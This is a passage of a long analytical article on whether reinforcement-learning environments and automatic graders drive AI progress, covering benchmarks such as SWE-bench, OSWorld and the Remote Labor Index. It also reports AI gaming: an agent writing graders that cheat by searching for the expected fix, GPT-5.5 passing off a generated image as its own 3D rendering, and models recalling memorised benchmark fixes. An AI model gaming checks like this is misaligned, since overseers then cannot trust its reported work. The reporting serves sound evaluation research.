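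The timing of progress adds a little support for the importance of practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on those three measures, which all lean heavily toward programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, although it also involves writing code and a program scores the results.

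The setting may explain the difference. On WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. If so, faster progress requires practice in a similar setting as well as work that a program can grade. That would support the weak version of the environment claim. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. In the same months, developers also began using much more computing power to generate answers, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain the other three accelerations.

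### Where systems improve themselves

Tan and colleagues used their five-rung ladder to examine where researchers have built self-improvement loops. In such a loop, an AI system examines its own failures, changes its training data, weights or supporting software, and checks whether the change helped. They counted 55 loops across 22 domains, 53 of them on the first three rungs, where the check is a test, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result. The other two were in robotic manipulation and in law, the latter for the narrow task of classifying criminal charges.

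The number of loops falls as grading gets harder (the Spearman correlation is −0.75, where −1 would mean that a harder rung always had fewer loops). The count rose from 22 to 55 in August 2026, and none of the additions was above the second rung. Eight domains have never had a loop.

Another possible explanation is that researchers build loops where models are already competent. Tan and colleagues tested this on the 17 domains for which they had exam scores. Loops were more common where scores were higher, with a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.45 when they compared domains at the same rung, which could plausibly be chance. The correlation between rung and loops was still −0.67 after they controlled for exam scores. In economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, models score between about 68% and 81% on exams, similar to their scores in domains where loops exist.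 Yet the charge classifier is the only loop in these five fields.

This pattern follows partly from the definition. A system can improve itself without people only if an automatic check can determine whether a change worked, so a count of loops is largely a count of automatic checks. Tan and colleagues also assigned the rungs themselves, while arguing that grading is the main constraint. The number of published loops also doesn't measure the rate of progress, so a domain with ten may be improving more slowly than one with none.

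The control for capability is also imperfect. On six pairs of benchmarks, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on tasks that resemble professional work than on an exam in the same field. A model that passes a law exam may still be poor at legal work, so some of the effect attributed to a shortage of graders could instead come from the models' lack of skill.

### Mathematics, where a program can check every step

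In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows. The check is quick to repeat and needs no expert, and confident writing doesn't affect the result. Mathematics is far ahead, as we would expect if the ease of grading determines the pace of progress. In METR's 2025 comparison, the time horizon on practice papers for a high-school competition doubled about every three months, one of the fastest rates in the study.

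By mid-2026, AI had moved on from competition problems to open research questions. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and shapes. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin includes this result among the year's main pieces of evidence about AI progress.

AI is also getting much faster at translating known proofs into a form that a computer can verify. A team of 1,000 agents running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. An earlier attempt with an unreleased Claude model took 11 days.

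Mathematics is in some ways better evidence for the role of grading than programming is. Wiblin gives three reasons why AI companies work so hard on coding: automatic feedback makes the training effective, programmers' high pay creates a large market, and better coding helps the companies automate their own research. Mathematics also allows automatic feedback but has a much smaller market, so sales alone can't explain its lead. Developers do have other reasons to work on it, because proving a famous theorem is good publicity and they hope mathematical reasoning will carry over to other work.

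The lead in mathematics supports reliable graders as a cause of fast progress, but it is weaker evidence about environments, because most mathematics problems don't need one. It therefore doesn't show how much a detailed environment would add in a domain without reliable graders. Pretraining data also contained plenty of worked mathematics, so this case can't separate the effect of graders from the effect of that text.

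### Finished work that people judge

Domains differ from one another in many ways at once. METR has also compared two grading standards within programming, which holds constant the supply of code, the commercial interest and the visual demands of the tasks.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four needed more tests of their own, and three of them had inadequate documentation. These four would have needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

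In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether each change came from an AI or a person. They approved only 68% of the human changes that the projects had previously accepted, so METR expressed each model's approval rate as a share of that figure. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

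Maintainers can require clean style as well as working code, while the tests check only whether the code works, so maintainer approval would be lower than the test scores however the models had been trained. The lower approval rate therefore doesn't show that agents learned only what the tests reward. The rate of improvement is more informative. Maintainer approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at release. METR calls this weak evidence. Moreover, the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so instructions about a project's standards might have closed part of the gap.

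The Remote Labor Index measures finished work outside programming, and its results are harder to reconcile with a strong emphasis on automatic grading. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the index as 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, collected from 358 freelancers. The projects include jewelry design, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

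The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 and about 16% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Measured in odds, the frontier improved about 27-fold in 13 months. The programming frontier in Krsteski and colleagues' data improved about 20-fold over a longer period. The two measures are too different to compare closely, but agents clearly improved at work that only people could judge.

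Better equipment probably accounts for some of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July results, each agent had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. These revision requests substitute for some of the feedback that a programmer gets from tests, but they come while the agent is working and don't change the model's weights.

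Another possible explanation is transfer from programming: an agent can build a 3D model or edit a video by writing code, so practice at programming might improve its design work. Developers may also have built environments for these applications and had models grade the results, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell.

If they did rely on model graders, the index shows how that could go wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and calibrated it on four older models, whose combined automation rate, as assessed by humans, was 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge overestimated the rate by factors of 2.3 and 2.9. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A grader has to open the 3D file and look at it to catch this, so a training run with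 a less careful grader would have rewarded the fake.

### Whether the gap is growing

In the November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A gap does exist. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI needed done. None met Epoch's standard for employees, though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

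Whether the gap is growing depends on the measure. In percentage points, it has been closing, because agents have gone from failing almost every project on the Remote Labor Index to succeeding on two in five, while many programming and mathematics benchmarks have no room left for improvement. But those benchmarks cannot measure progress made since models reached the top, and in that time AI has advanced from competition problems to open research problems in mathematics. Nothing comparable has happened in animation or floor plans. Kapoor and colleagues could well be right about what the best systems can accomplish, even though benchmark scores are converging.

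Agents also do about as well on some open-ended work as on work that can be checked automatically. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of professional workflows with verifiable outcomes in 55 sub-industries. The top pass rate on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is 45.9%, close to the top score on the Remote Labor Index, which covers open-ended work. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, but verifiable outcomes haven't made professional workflows easy for agents.

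Programming doesn't always improve the most from one model to the next. NewsBricks reports that between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 32.4% to 49.1%, while the score on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. The improvement in robot control extended to tasks on which Anthropic had never explicitly trained the model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A simulator can check a robot's movements, so the result is compatible with the idea that agents improve faster where their work is easy to grade, but it also suggests that a model can improve quickly in a domain without practicing the exact tasks in the test.

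### Whether models simply see too poorly

Difficulty with visual perception is a serious alternative explanation for slow progress on computer use and design, because programming and mathematics are almost entirely text. METR notes that the OSWorld paper found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures. The agents often had a sound plan but clicked in the wrong place.

METR suggests that the misplaced clicks may partly reflect poor tools for controlling the screen rather than poor visual perception. But in July 2026 the Center for AI Safety still described operating professional software as the kind of skill at which agents are weakest. Agents also need to know how the software works, which they might learn by practicing in the right environments. Mistakes also compound over a long task, so an agent that only occasionally misreads a screen could still fail most of the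 time.

Weak visual perception can't be the whole explanation, however. The legal work in HarveyAI-Lab consists largely of documents, yet agents almost never met every criterion. METR also found short time horizons on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which agents could read the page's underlying text instead of viewing a screenshot. Weak perception plausibly explains part of the lag in design, computer use and robotics, but it doesn't explain the lag in law or economics well.

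### Selection and confounding

Researchers tend to build benchmarks from work they can score easily. METR points out that agents are also easy to improve at such tasks through reinforcement learning, and that people may choose domains in which they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in its data. Comparisons therefore leave out much of the work in which progress should be slowest if reinforcement-learning environments speed it up. This probably makes progress look more uniform than it is, and may be one reason METR found similar rates in most domains.

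Defective tasks also distort the comparison. When Shi and colleagues audited the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, reviewers rejected about a third as broken. In one task, a correct solution failed because the grader checked for exact wording in log messages that the instructions never mentioned. A domain with newer or less carefully checked benchmarks could appear to lag because some of its tasks are impossible to pass.

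Meng and colleagues note that researchers usually test new models with new software for running agents, so they can't tell which caused an improvement. To avoid this problem, their study used a benchmark in which models write a program directly from a problem statement. Models released since September 2024 solved about 25% of the hardest problems, compared with the 18% predicted from their other scores. That establishes a small gain in competitive programming beyond the general rise in ability, but no one has made a similarly controlled comparison between domains such as programming and accounting.

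The likely causes of faster progress also vary together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Programming has good graders, plentiful text, little need for vision, strong commercial demand and AI developers who understand the work. Wiblin reports that METR and many others consider the density of feedback the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest, and the benchmark comparisons are broadly consistent with that. But the amount of code on the web would also predict fast progress in programming.

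A few domains help to separate these causes. Law and history have enormous written records, and models do well on exams in both, yet agents still struggle with much of the actual work. Plentiful text is therefore not sufficient, though the kind of text may matter. A court judgment or a history book shows little of how its author worked, while a code repository often preserves every intermediate change. Market size doesn't explain why mathematics advanced quickly, since it lacks a large market. Legal work requires little vision, so poor vision is unlikely to be what holds it back. No single rival explanation accounts for the whole pattern, but several together might, and comparing five groups of benchmarks can't separate that many causes.

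## Before and after: software engineering and computer use

Developers built large numbers of environments for software engineering and computer use between 2024 and 2026, and researchers kept testing agents throughout. Readers can therefore compare agents' performance in each domain before and after the environments arrived, though much else also changed in those years.

### How old repairs become tasks

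The code-hosting site GitHub holds millions of past repairs. Programmers propose edits to a project by submitting a pull request, often to address an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. If the pull request includes tests, the record already contains an instruction (the issue), a starting state (the code before the edits) and a grader (the tests).

Researchers first used such records to test agents. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that people screened, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) recounts. Getting old code to run was the slow part, since each project depends on particular versions of other software and people had to work these out by hand. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the work in four steps:

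1. They collected about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories. They kept those that the project had merged (accepted), that resolved a single issue, that added or changed tests, and that touched between 1 and 15 files. About 153,400 remained.
2. A language model read each project's setup files and wrote an installation recipe. When a recipe failed, the model read the error messages and revised it. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories.
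3. They ran the pull request's tests on the old code, then again with the human fix in place. At least one test had to fail the first time. Every test that had failed then had to pass, and every test that had passed had to keep passing.
4. They discarded everything else, which left 21,336 tasks, or just under 5% of the original pull requests.

In the calendar example, the leap-year test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so the task is kept. But this check shows only that the tests distinguish the original fix from the original bug. They might still reject a different fix that is equally good. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests were sound, and it agreed with human raters 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common answer.

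Most pull requests fail these filters, so Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the procedure in *SWE-smith*. They got the current version of a repository running once and then broke it repeatedly. A model inserted subtle errors into working functions, or rewrote functions from their descriptions, getting some wrong. A simple program deleted loops or swapped operators. The researchers also had a model undo old pull requests, and they combined single bugs into harder ones. They kept the bugs that broke at least one existing test, about half of the total, and had a model write a report for each.

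The result was 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The $1,360 works out to less than three cents per task, although it covers bug reports for only 10,000 of them.

### From tens of thousands of tasks to hundreds of thousands

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can run, have published some task counts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks. An agent running DeepSeek's own model installed the software for these tasks. A better coding model therefore helps its developer make more coding environments, so environments can be a result of progress as well as a cause of it.

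Collections grew quickly after that. In January 2026, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reported about 120,000 coding-agent tasks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) described more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages, after better tools raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%. Sizes vary, though, and *GLM-5* (2026) reported only a little over 10,000.

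The largest collection comes from Alibaba. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 environments. The agent that built them had to write a grader for each one, and it sometimes cheated by searching the source files for the text of the expected fix without running the program. Such a grader passes the before-and-after check, so the researchers added a step in which a language model inspected each grader and sent back any that cheated this way.

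Developers also share and buy tasks. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages in *SWE-rebench V2*, plus more than 120,000 with less preparation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of tasks from the developer, vendors and public collections, including SWE-smith and SWE-rebench V2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes another source, coding sessions recorded by the company's employees and outside partners and filtered to keep complex tasks and those the model did badly on. A hospital or a law firm might have similar recordings of its work, but an AI company can draw on coding sessions that its own staff produce every day.

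The leading American companies say much less. Kourabi and Patel (2026) infer in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that these companies mine pull requests and insert bugs in much the same way.

### The path of SWE-bench Verified

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compiles scores from developers and independent testers. The last column below shows these scores as odds (successes per failure).

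| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | 1.0 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 32 |

The odds grow about 5.8-fold a year in a curve fitted to 14 such scores. Growth looks fastest at the end of the series, after the large open collections appeared, but the benchmark is also least trustworthy there, so the timing is weak evidence that the collections sped up growth.

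OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that fixed every bug correctly, but differently from the original fix, could plausibly have scored only about 84%. An agent that scores 97% is passing most of the faulty tests, and one way to pass them is to remember the original fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

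The intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has longer tasks, and scores on it were lower. *Vibe Coding* uses the gap between Verified and Pro scores to measure how inflated the older scores were: 95.0% against 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, and 88.6% against 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap now seems to overstate the inflation, because Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of Pro's 731 public tasks. In one of these tasks, an agent had to list installed Mac applications. Agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample".

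On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Faulty tasks probably caused much of the earlier shortfall, although some of the repairs also made the instructions more explicit. Dan and colleagues cut off internet access during these runs. An earlier check had found a frontier model copying published fixes word for word on 351 tasks it had "solved", and only 237 of those solutions held up with GitHub blocked. However, blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from recalling fixes it saw in training, and the published fixes are older than the models.

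Agents have become very good at repairing existing projects, but nobody knows exactly how good they were at each date. They have more room to improve on newer coding tests, such as FrontierCode 2.0.

### Copies of websites and desktop programs

Computer use had no equivalent of GitHub's archive. Agents can't practice well on live websites because layouts change, sites may block automated visitors, and nobody can undo the effects of earlier visits, so developers build copies. Kourabi and Patel report that vendors hire programmers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied sites, at about $20,000 each, to develop ChatGPT Agent. Labs can reuse the copies for later models, and they use recordings of past attempts in other stages of training.

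They also describe computer use as a long-standing priority at Anthropic. This is their own reporting, and the companies' public statements give less detail. OpenAI said in January 2025 that its first computer-use agent combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it had trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that Claude had learned to use other software surprisingly fast. If so, the first gains required very few environments.

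The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Chinese developer of open-weight models, gives much more detail. In a typical task, the agent gets a workbook and a spreadsheet program and must produce a PDF with the overdue invoices highlighted. The grader then checks the saved PDF. The developer also rebuilt websites for agents to work in.

The model first imitated more than 100,000 recordings of computer use, totaling over four million steps, that an AI judge had approved. It then imitated about 3,000 long recordings that had passed a program's check. Finally, it was trained with reinforcement learning on about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks. The developer had run each candidate task at least five times and kept those with both successes and failures, because GRPO requires both. The model therefore learned from most of the practice in these environments by imitation, and the reinforcement-learning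 stage used far fewer tasks than the coding collections contain.

Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, have risen a lot. A script grades each task by inspecting the final state of the machine. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) gives the original 2024 results as 12.24% for the best model and 72.36% for people. OpenAI's agent reached 38.1% in January 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% and GPT-5.5 had reached 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, according to a table from R&D World (2026). The highest score in the table was 85.4%.

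Scores on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copied websites, started at a similar level. GPT-4 completed about 14% of the tasks in 2023, and OpenAI's agent completed 58.1% in January 2025. Developers have since begun to report scores on a revised version, WebArena-Verified, which aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder successor with 108 tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and email, and a new message changes the requirements partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks in June 2026, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Opus 5 took the lead a month later.

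Task length alone could account for that drop. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, which is 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld, or 5.6 doublings. If each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by the amount typical of METR's software tasks, an agent that succeeds on 83.5% of the short tasks should succeed on about 15% of the long ones. Opus 4.8 succeeded slightly more often than that.

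### Could something else have raised the scores?

Better mouse control must be part of the reason agents improved at computer use. In 2024, misplaced clicks were common in OSWorld failures. By June 2026, the *OSWorld 2.0* analysis found that agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. Some of the improvement in mouse control needed no environment. NorthCUA's first training stage included about 40,000 examples that paired a screenshot and a description with the correct place to click.

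Agents can also improve at computer use without better vision. *SmartSnap* (2025) describes agents that operated phone apps from a text description of the screen, with no image. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised success rates by up to 26 points for a model with 8 billion weights and 17 points for one with 30 billion. The experiment used text to keep weak vision from limiting the agents, so the gains must come from planning, knowledge of the apps or better use of the controls.

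Stronger pretrained models are harder to rule out as an explanation. The most useful evidence comes from OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so its gains over about 18 months came from later training. GPT-4o solved at most 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified in the results that Yang, Lieret and colleagues collected, and GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The odds of solving a task therefore rose almost fivefold without a new pretrained model. However, later training includes much besides environments, such as mathematics problems and expert-written examples. Kourabi and Patel also say that Anthropic and Google gained a lot from pretraining in the same period.

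NorthCUA's largest model, with 397 billion weights, outscored two general models with more than a trillion weights each, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, on the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld-Verified and WebArena-Verified. Specialized training evidently made up for the difference in size, although most of that training was imitation.

The scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and passes back the results, matters less than one might expect. GPT-4o solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 38.8% with another, which roughly doubles the odds of solving a task. In 2026, Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models with three scaffolds each. One model scored 84.1% with its worst scaffold and 91.6% with its best, again about a doubling of the odds, while the other two models varied by less than two points. Across 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found that the range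 between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. Doubling the odds is useful, but it is small compared with the more than thirtyfold rise in the odds on SWE-bench Verified.

Tuning to the benchmark is a more serious worry, at least for small models. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a new set of desktop tasks. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, which had scored 52.3% on OSWorld, succeeded at 5.7% of them, and EvoCUA-8B fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. The new tasks are harder, but GPT-5.4 still succeeded at 68.3%. Either the small models had learned OSWorld's particular programs and task types, or their skills were too fragile to work in a new setting. Either way, their OSWorld scores overstated how well they could use a computer. The leading models held up much better, so benchmark tuning probably explains less of their improvement.

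### Reinforcement learning on its own

A few experiments measure the same model just before and after reinforcement learning, which rules out most of these alternatives. Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on their GitHub tasks, after removing pull requests that overlapped with known benchmarks. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests code repair in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. In *CodeMidas* (2026), training on 5,545 tasks built from existing source code raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers many kinds of command-line work, from 63.7% to 72.2%.

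Both gains multiply the odds of success by about 1.5. The weak version of the environment claim, that a model improves in a domain when it trains there, therefore holds in software. But matching the rise on SWE-bench Verified since October 2024 would take between eight and nine such gains in a row. Leading companies may well have achieved that over many rounds of training with far more computing power, though these experiments don't show that they did.

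Environments also produce examples for models to imitate, and the gains from imitation can be larger than those from reinforcement learning. Yang, Lieret and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt SWE-smith tasks, kept 5,016 successful recordings and trained a smaller model to copy them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. Chen and colleagues did the same with 500,000 successful recordings and raised a stronger model from 50.3% to over 61%. The environments deserve only part of the credit, for separating successes from failures, because much of the skill came from the model that made the recordings. Counting only the gains from reinforcement learning would still leave out the environments' contribution here.

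### How well the dates line up

In software, the public record of available environments can't be matched month by month to the scores of closed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified in October 2024, six months before SWE-smith and more than a year before DeepSeek published its count. The companies with the best models may have had private collections of environments by then, so this doesn't refute the claim that agents improve faster in domains that have them.

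Computer use fits a little better, because OSWorld scores were very low before developers started buying copies of websites and high afterward. Yet the odds of success on OSWorld grew about 5.5-fold a year between the original paper and June 2026, almost the same rate as on SWE-bench Verified. METR's time horizons also grew at similar rates in the two domains, which is hard to explain if the number of environments determines how fast agents improve. Perhaps computer use needed fewer environments, as Anthropic's experience with a calculator and a text editor suggests.

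A before-and-after record can thus show that large gains followed the arrival of environments, and that some other factors were too small to explain those gains alone. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the environments, because no leading developer has released an otherwise identical model trained without them. These two domains also reveal little about work such as legal advice, where a developer would first have to invent a grader.

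## Training experiments: what environments teach and how far it carries

Open-weight models allow a cleaner test than the record of closed ones, because researchers can train several copies of the same model, change only the practice each copy gets, and test them all on the same tasks. These experiments show fairly clearly that practice in an environment makes an agent better at similar work. How much of that improvement carries over to other work varies widely, and nearly all the evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones.

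### More environments, more tasks or more attempts

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more environments, more tasks or more rollouts per task. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the three in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* by varying one at a time. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on mathematics with a Python tool, code repair, websites and everyday apps. The main runs, on mathematics, used 8 to 256 environments, 320 to 10,240 tasks, and 1 to 32 rollouts per task-environment pair.

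Training used about two million rollouts over 1,000 updates, regardless of the number of environments. With 256 environments, the model visited each one a thirty-second as often as with 8, so any improvement had to come from variety.

He and colleagues convert the success rate p on held-out problems into a loss, L = −ln p, and fit a curve to each set of runs:

L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts, K sets the scale, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D gets. The rest of the loss is reducible, and each doubling of D multiplies it by 2^(−α). For environments, α is 0.41 and 2^(−0.41) is about 0.75, so doubling their number removes about a quarter of the reducible loss.

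| What grows | α | Reducible loss removed by one doubling | Growth needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5-fold |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14-fold |
| Rollouts per pairing | 0.11 | 7% | about 550-fold |

The 550-fold figure is far outside the experiment's range. Extra rollouts probably help so little because, once a group contains enough successes and failures to compare, adding more mainly makes the comparison more precise. The three exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain that He and colleagues tried.

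The size of the exponents is harder to believe. Before the main runs, He and colleagues ran a calibration with the 8-billion-weight model on the same mathematics tasks. Doubling the environments from 128 to 256 raised success from 30.4% to 31.2%. With the fitted L∞ of about 0.10, removing a quarter of the reducible loss would have raised it to nearly 40%. Environments also did not stand out from the other factors in the calibration. Quadrupling their number, up to the value used in the later runs, added 3.1 points, while the same increase added 3.0 points for tasks and 5.2 for rollouts. The researchers say they claim only the order of the exponents, not their values, but the calibration gives some reason to doubt the order too.

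They also tested the formulas as a guide to allocating a budget. At the largest budget, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the recommended mix reached 51.3%. A recipe that put nearly the whole budget into rollouts reached 42.9%, but as described it also keeps the model small, so the difference may not be due to the data alone.

### New worlds and new tasks in old ones

In the mathematics runs, all the environments were versions of one Python tool. Some versions kept variables between calls, while others cut off output after 200 characters or blocked a common library. Practice with many versions could teach a model to cope with an unfamiliar tool, but none of them is a new workplace, so the exponent of 0.41 doesn't measure how much adding a new workplace would help.

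Experiments by He and colleagues compared training on new worlds with training on new variants of an old one, in code repair, apps and websites. A new world is a different repository, app or site with its own contents. A variant keeps the contents but changes, say, the command for editing files or the format of test results. The researchers kept the number of environments at 64 and the amount of training fixed. The code-repair setups ranged from 64 variants of one repository to eight variants each of eight repositories. Success on SWE-bench Verified, which uses repositories outside the training set, rose from 18.0% with one training repository to 26.1% with eight. The same change for apps raised success from 28.1% to 36.5%.

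This comparison is the best evidence in the study, and it needs no fitted curve. The exponents fitted to it are 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants. New tasks in existing environments have an exponent of 0.24 to 0.27, so new variants help about as much as new tasks, and new worlds help more than either. When the researchers changed only the content, such as the starting data, in a separate mathematics run, the exponent was 0.07.

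The calendar program from the first section suggests why. An agent that has fixed the leap-year bug there can start on a second bug in the same repository already knowing where the date functions are and how to run the tests. If it only ever works in that repository, it can score well by remembering such details. In a payroll program it has to learn new ones, so it is rewarded for looking around before it edits anything. He and colleagues also found that extra tasks add almost nothing when there are only a few environments, which fits this account.

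However, the gains from adding repositories shrank quickly. Success was 18.0% with one repository, 22.4% with two, 25.2% with four and 26.1% with eight. Part of the slowdown may come from having fewer variants per repository as the number of repositories grew, and these results don't show what would happen with thousands of repositories. The website runs are even weaker evidence of transfer to new environments, because the test tasks used the same five sites as the training tasks.

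By the study's calculations, a new world is the best use of money only if it costs less than about $40, and He et al. think a repository with a working test setup probably costs more. OpenAI reportedly paid about $20,000 for each copied website. The two figures are compatible because the $40 limit comes from training runs that used very little computing power, and a company whose runs cost millions can sensibly pay much more for variety.

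### How much synthetic data a model tolerates

Real environments are scarce, so many developers have a model generate environments, tasks or rollouts. He et al. mixed real and synthetic data to find how much synthetic data it took for success to fall 5% below the level reached with real data alone. It took 9.4 synthetic environments for each real one, 3.4 synthetic tasks for each real task, and 1.4 synthetic rollouts for each real rollout. So about 90% of the environments could be synthetic before success fell that far, but only 58% of the rollouts.

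They attribute the order to how firmly something outside the model constrains each kind of data. A generated environment is a program that the computer runs at every step. A generated task only needs an answer that a grader can check, so it can drift from what a person would ask for. A generated rollout reflects the model's own habits, so training on it strengthens both good and bad ones.

Running a program shows only that it works. A simulated hospital could run without errors even if its patients recovered on an unrealistic schedule. He and colleagues measured the ratio of 9.4 on versions of a Python tool, where there is little to get wrong. That ratio is probably too optimistic for a domain where the builder can misunderstand the work being simulated.

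### From ten environments to two thousand

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used far more environments, 1,978 in total. Each is a themed database that an agent assembled from the web, with tools for reading and changing it. They trained models with 8 billion weights on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or all of the environments, then tested them on four kinds of work from outside benchmarks: database administration, web search, long sequences of function calls and customer service for an airline.

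The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. It rose fastest between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that.

The environments may not account for the whole increase. The 18.4% matches the original Qwen3 model's average score on these four tests. Before reinforcement learning, Dong and colleagues had their models imitate 40,000 recordings from one of ByteDance's own models, so the first increase from zero environments probably combines the effects of imitation and practice. But if all the trained models went through the same imitation stage, imitation can't explain why 500 environments did better than 10. Dong and colleagues also don't report in their scaling analysis whether the total amount of practice stayed fixed, as it did in He and colleagues' mathematics runs. Half of the average gain came from web search alone, where the score rose from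 7.0% to 47.0%.

Dong and colleagues also trained the model on tasks that targeted its weaknesses. A second agent reviewed the trained model's failures, identified the environments where it did badly, and wrote guidelines for new tasks in them. After two rounds, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 29.5% to 38.1% on database administration, with most of the gain in the first round. They report no comparison with the same amount of untargeted training, so the targeting itself may have contributed little.

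### Fewer environments with better graders

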